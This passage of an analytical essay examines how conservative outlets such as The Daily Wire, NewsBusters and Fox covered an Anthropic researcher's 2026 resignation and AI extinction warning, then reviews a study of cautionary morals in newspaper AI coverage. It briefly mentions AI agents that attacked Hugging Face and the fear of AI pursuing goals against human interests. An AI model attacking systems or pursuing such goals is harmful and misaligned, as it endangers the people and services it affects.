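The Wall Street Journal, a business newspaper, raised the consequences for companies at the start of *Trump Says AI Doesn't Need More Guardrails* (Schwartz, 2026), which opened with Trump's claim that the safety fears would ruin the industry financially and help China. The article soon moved on to public opposition to data centres, citing a March Gallup poll in which nearly half of respondents strongly opposed building them locally. It also reported that industry leaders were issuing increasingly urgent warnings about their own technology, and its opening did not endorse Trump's dismissal of the fears.

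### The argument that the warning was a ploy

The Daily Wire made the fullest case against Coxon. Its commentary argued that Anthropic was falling behind OpenAI and wanted regulatory capture, in which a company gains influence over its regulators and uses the rules to keep competitors out. It said that frightening the public would help bring about such rules. It called Coxon's resignation "an op" and people who talk about AI killing everyone "hysterics".

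Its evidence was mostly about timing and money. Coxon had been at Anthropic for five months at most, and The Wall Street Journal did not mention this until the tenth paragraph of its story. Within 15 minutes of his post on X, officers of three non-profits that campaign on or research AI risk had shared it. All three had links to funding from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic.

The speed of the response and the newspaper exclusive suggest that Coxon planned his announcement, and perhaps that he told some people in advance. They don't show that he was acting for Anthropic. Groups that work on AI risk would probably have shared a warning like his regardless of who funded them. Coxon also accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, which is awkward for a company that wants to seem uniquely safe.

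The financial argument has a similar weakness. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon told Axios he left two months before his stock options would have vested. The Daily Wire had seen reports that his Anthropic stock would not vest, but noted that he might still own part of OpenAI. A stake in OpenAI could give him a reason to make AI in general sound powerful, but it would also give him a reason not to help Anthropic damage OpenAI, which counts against the regulatory capture theory.

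The Daily Wire's objections to the danger itself are stronger, because they would matter even if Coxon's motives were pure. It pointed out that hacking a website differs greatly from hacking a nuclear power plant, whose control systems are usually separate from the internet. It also complained that nobody had explained how AI would kill all humans. But Coxon was mainly worried about future systems that could improve themselves, not the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The engineered virus that Bengio feared would not require access to a power plant, and the Daily Wire itself cited a warning that AI could make harmful biological agents easier to create.

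At NewsBusters, Bonilla made the same charge against journalists, writing that the "Elitist Media" appeared to be campaigning for regulatory capture on behalf of the AI industry. The site returned to the subject on 20 September with Waters (2026), *Washington Week Host*, about a PBS programme. Ten days later, Houck (2026), *We Are DOOMED*, accused ABC and CBS in its full headline of a "melt down" after a White House AI summit produced no regulations. CBS had gone from a good example to a bad one in about two weeks. Its coverage may have changed, or the two writers may have been judging different programmes or issues, since the later headline was about regulation.

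Two days after the resignation, the conservative site Townhall questioned the official account of it. Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, wrote in the headline that the story had become "a lot more complicated", and the site's keywords for the article included "AI fearmongering". Its sister site RedState published Becker (2026), *Second Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Quits*, which called another researcher's next move "a Major Red Flag for AI". That headline could be a warning about AI or about the people who want to regulate it, so headlines alone are a poor basis for classifying outlets.

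This kind of suspicion began outside conservative media. In 2023 Marche argued in The Guardian that predictions of doom advertised AI companies, and Griffin made a related argument in The Independent. The conservative versions of 2026 added the Democratic Party as a beneficiary. According to Basu, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and the other hosts of the podcast All-In suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) linked to the election season and to competition from open-source AI.

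Trump, The Daily Wire and Bonilla agreed that the public should distrust the warnings, but they gave incompatible reasons. Trump asked why industry leaders would call for rules that would bankrupt them. The Daily Wire and Bonilla, whose theory was regulatory capture, thought the rules would protect those companies. Strict rules could ruin one company and help another, but the same rules can't both bankrupt Anthropic and give it the protection it was accused of seeking.

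### Whether the right turned against the warnings or split

Whether the danger from AI is real and whether the people warning about it have honest motives are separate questions. Two possible readings of right-leaning coverage in September 2026 combine them. One is that right-leaning media turned against extinction warnings, and the other is that they split between outlets that relayed the warnings and outlets that called them a ploy.

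| Item | View of the danger | View of the motives |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtz's column, Fox News, October 2025 | Joked about it, then shared the worry | Did not question them |
| Baier's interview, Fox News, 9 September 2026 | Let Coxon make his case | Asked about coordination |
| The Daily Wire, September 2026 | Real, but rapid extinction "ridiculous" | Called the resignation an "op" |
| Bonilla, NewsBusters, 15 September 2026 | "Hysterical fears" | Accused the media of a campaign |
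| "Broadcast Bias" column, Fox News, 19 September 2026 | "Panic" | Accused broadcasters of wanting to scare viewers |

The evidence that outlets generally turned against the warnings is weak. Baier's interview, the Outnumbered discussion and The Wall Street Journal's exclusive all gave Coxon's fears a wide audience. Fox's mocking column appeared five days after Trump's posts, but the timing is only weak evidence that the channel followed the president. A news interview and a column of media criticism have different purposes, and Fox could have published both in the same week without changing its position. Comparing Special Report's coverage before and after 14 September would be a fairer test.

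Trump's posts also cannot have started the argument about a ploy, because Townhall's article appeared four days before them and Sacks and his co-hosts had spoken the previous week. The Daily Wire's commentary said Coxon's television appearances were "last night", so it dates from about 10 September. This order of events better fits Basu's account, in which Trump added his own grievances to a story already popular among his Silicon Valley allies.

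Coverage was divided within outlets and even within single articles. Fox relayed a warning about catastrophic AI risk but also ridiculed other broadcasters for doing so. One headline linked from its column combined mockery of "AI hysteria" with the claim that the stakes "could be far higher" than those of Y2K, the computer date problem that people feared would cause chaos in 2000.

A Daily Wire commentary is the clearest case of one writer holding both views. The writer leaned towards scepticism about AI and had for years wanted the government to take its dangers seriously. The writer saw the core risk as AI developing goals that conflict with human interests, and said this was "not some kind of outlandish James Cameron fantasy". The writer wanted some controls, and criticised both conservatives who would do nothing and Democrats who, in the writer's view, wanted total power over the industry.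 The writer's main fear about regulation was that the left would use AI for censorship, which resembles complaints about "woke AI" in earlier conservative coverage.

Other conservatives supported parts of the warnings. Steve Bannon, a longtime ally of Trump, told Reuters that AI's national security risks justified at least a basic regulatory framework, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. The three Republicans in The Daily Wire's count were Senator Ted Cruz and Representatives Anna Paulina Luna and Nathaniel Moran. They and Bannon endorsed regulation, but a person can want rules about hacking or national security without expecting AI to cause extinction. Megyn Kelly came closer to endorsing the extinction warnings in spring 2026, when she said people were not talking enough about an existential threat.

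Conservative criticism of other outlets also complicates counts of extinction stories, because software could classify a NewsBusters post ridiculing ABC's warnings as a story about existential risk. Such criticism may account for some of the larger share of coverage that right-rated outlets gave the subject up to 2024.

### Cautionary stories in North American newspapers

Fox and NewsBusters accused mainstream journalists of preferring frightening predictions about AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) provides some evidence on whether established newspapers do this, though its data end two years before Coxon's resignation and it did not measure extinction coverage separately. It analysed 12,924 articles published since the beginning of 2022 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were mainly about AI. The other 4,000,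 split equally among the regions, matched the search for AI but were mainly about something else.

The North American outlets were The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times, The Washington Post and Canada's Globe and Mail. They supplied 2,832 of the articles about AI, 39% of which came from the Journal.

Piper and Pearman asked two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state the moral of each article in one sentence and reduce it to one to three keywords. For example, the moral of an article about a hospital that bought faulty software might be that organisations should test AI before relying on it, with the keywords "responsibility" and "safety". The researchers counted a moral as cautionary if any keyword was on a list of 13, which also included risk, privacy, fairness and trust. A story about a bank protecting its customers' data could therefore count as cautionary, as could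 a warning about extinction.

North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than those from the other regions. The gap fell to 5.0 points among articles with similar sentiment, so differences in sentiment accounted for about two thirds of the original gap. The remaining gap was with China and India, since North America and the Middle East were almost the same after this adjustment.

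| Estimated chance of negative sentiment | North America | Other regions |
|---|---|---|
| Articles mainly about AI | 33.1% | 12.8% to 14.7% |
| Articles mainly about other subjects | 40.8% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

Piper and Pearman conclude that North American newspapers are more negative in general, and that this explains much of their caution about AI. If so, the papers treated AI more gently than other subjects. Part of the gap between the North American and Chinese groups may also reflect unusually cheerful coverage in the Chinese group, which includes the state-owned China Daily.

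The appendix casts some doubt on this explanation, because it shows that the researchers asked the language models how a story represents AI, not how negative the story is as a whole. If they used the same instructions for articles mainly about other subjects, the lower row of the table may not measure general negativity. Adjusting for sentiment would also remove part of what the study set out to measure, since a negative picture of AI and a cautionary moral about AI are closely related.

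The odds of a cautionary keyword were about half as high with GPT-4o as with Gemini, a difference roughly as large as the one between North America and China before the adjustment. Both models processed every article, so this difference does not create the regional gap. However, the proportion of stories found to have a cautionary moral depends heavily on which model is used.

Piper and Pearman do not give separate results for each newspaper. They repeated the adjusted comparison 12 times, leaving out a different outlet each time, and the gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points. No single newspaper therefore produced the North American result, but The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal could still differ considerably. North American articles were more negative about AI in politics, law, media and entertainment, and more positive about it in finance, semiconductors, retail and healthcare,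 so the Journal's focus on business could make its coverage look less worried overall. Piper and Pearman have released their labels for every article, so other researchers could check this by comparing the Journal with the other three newspapers one industry at a time.
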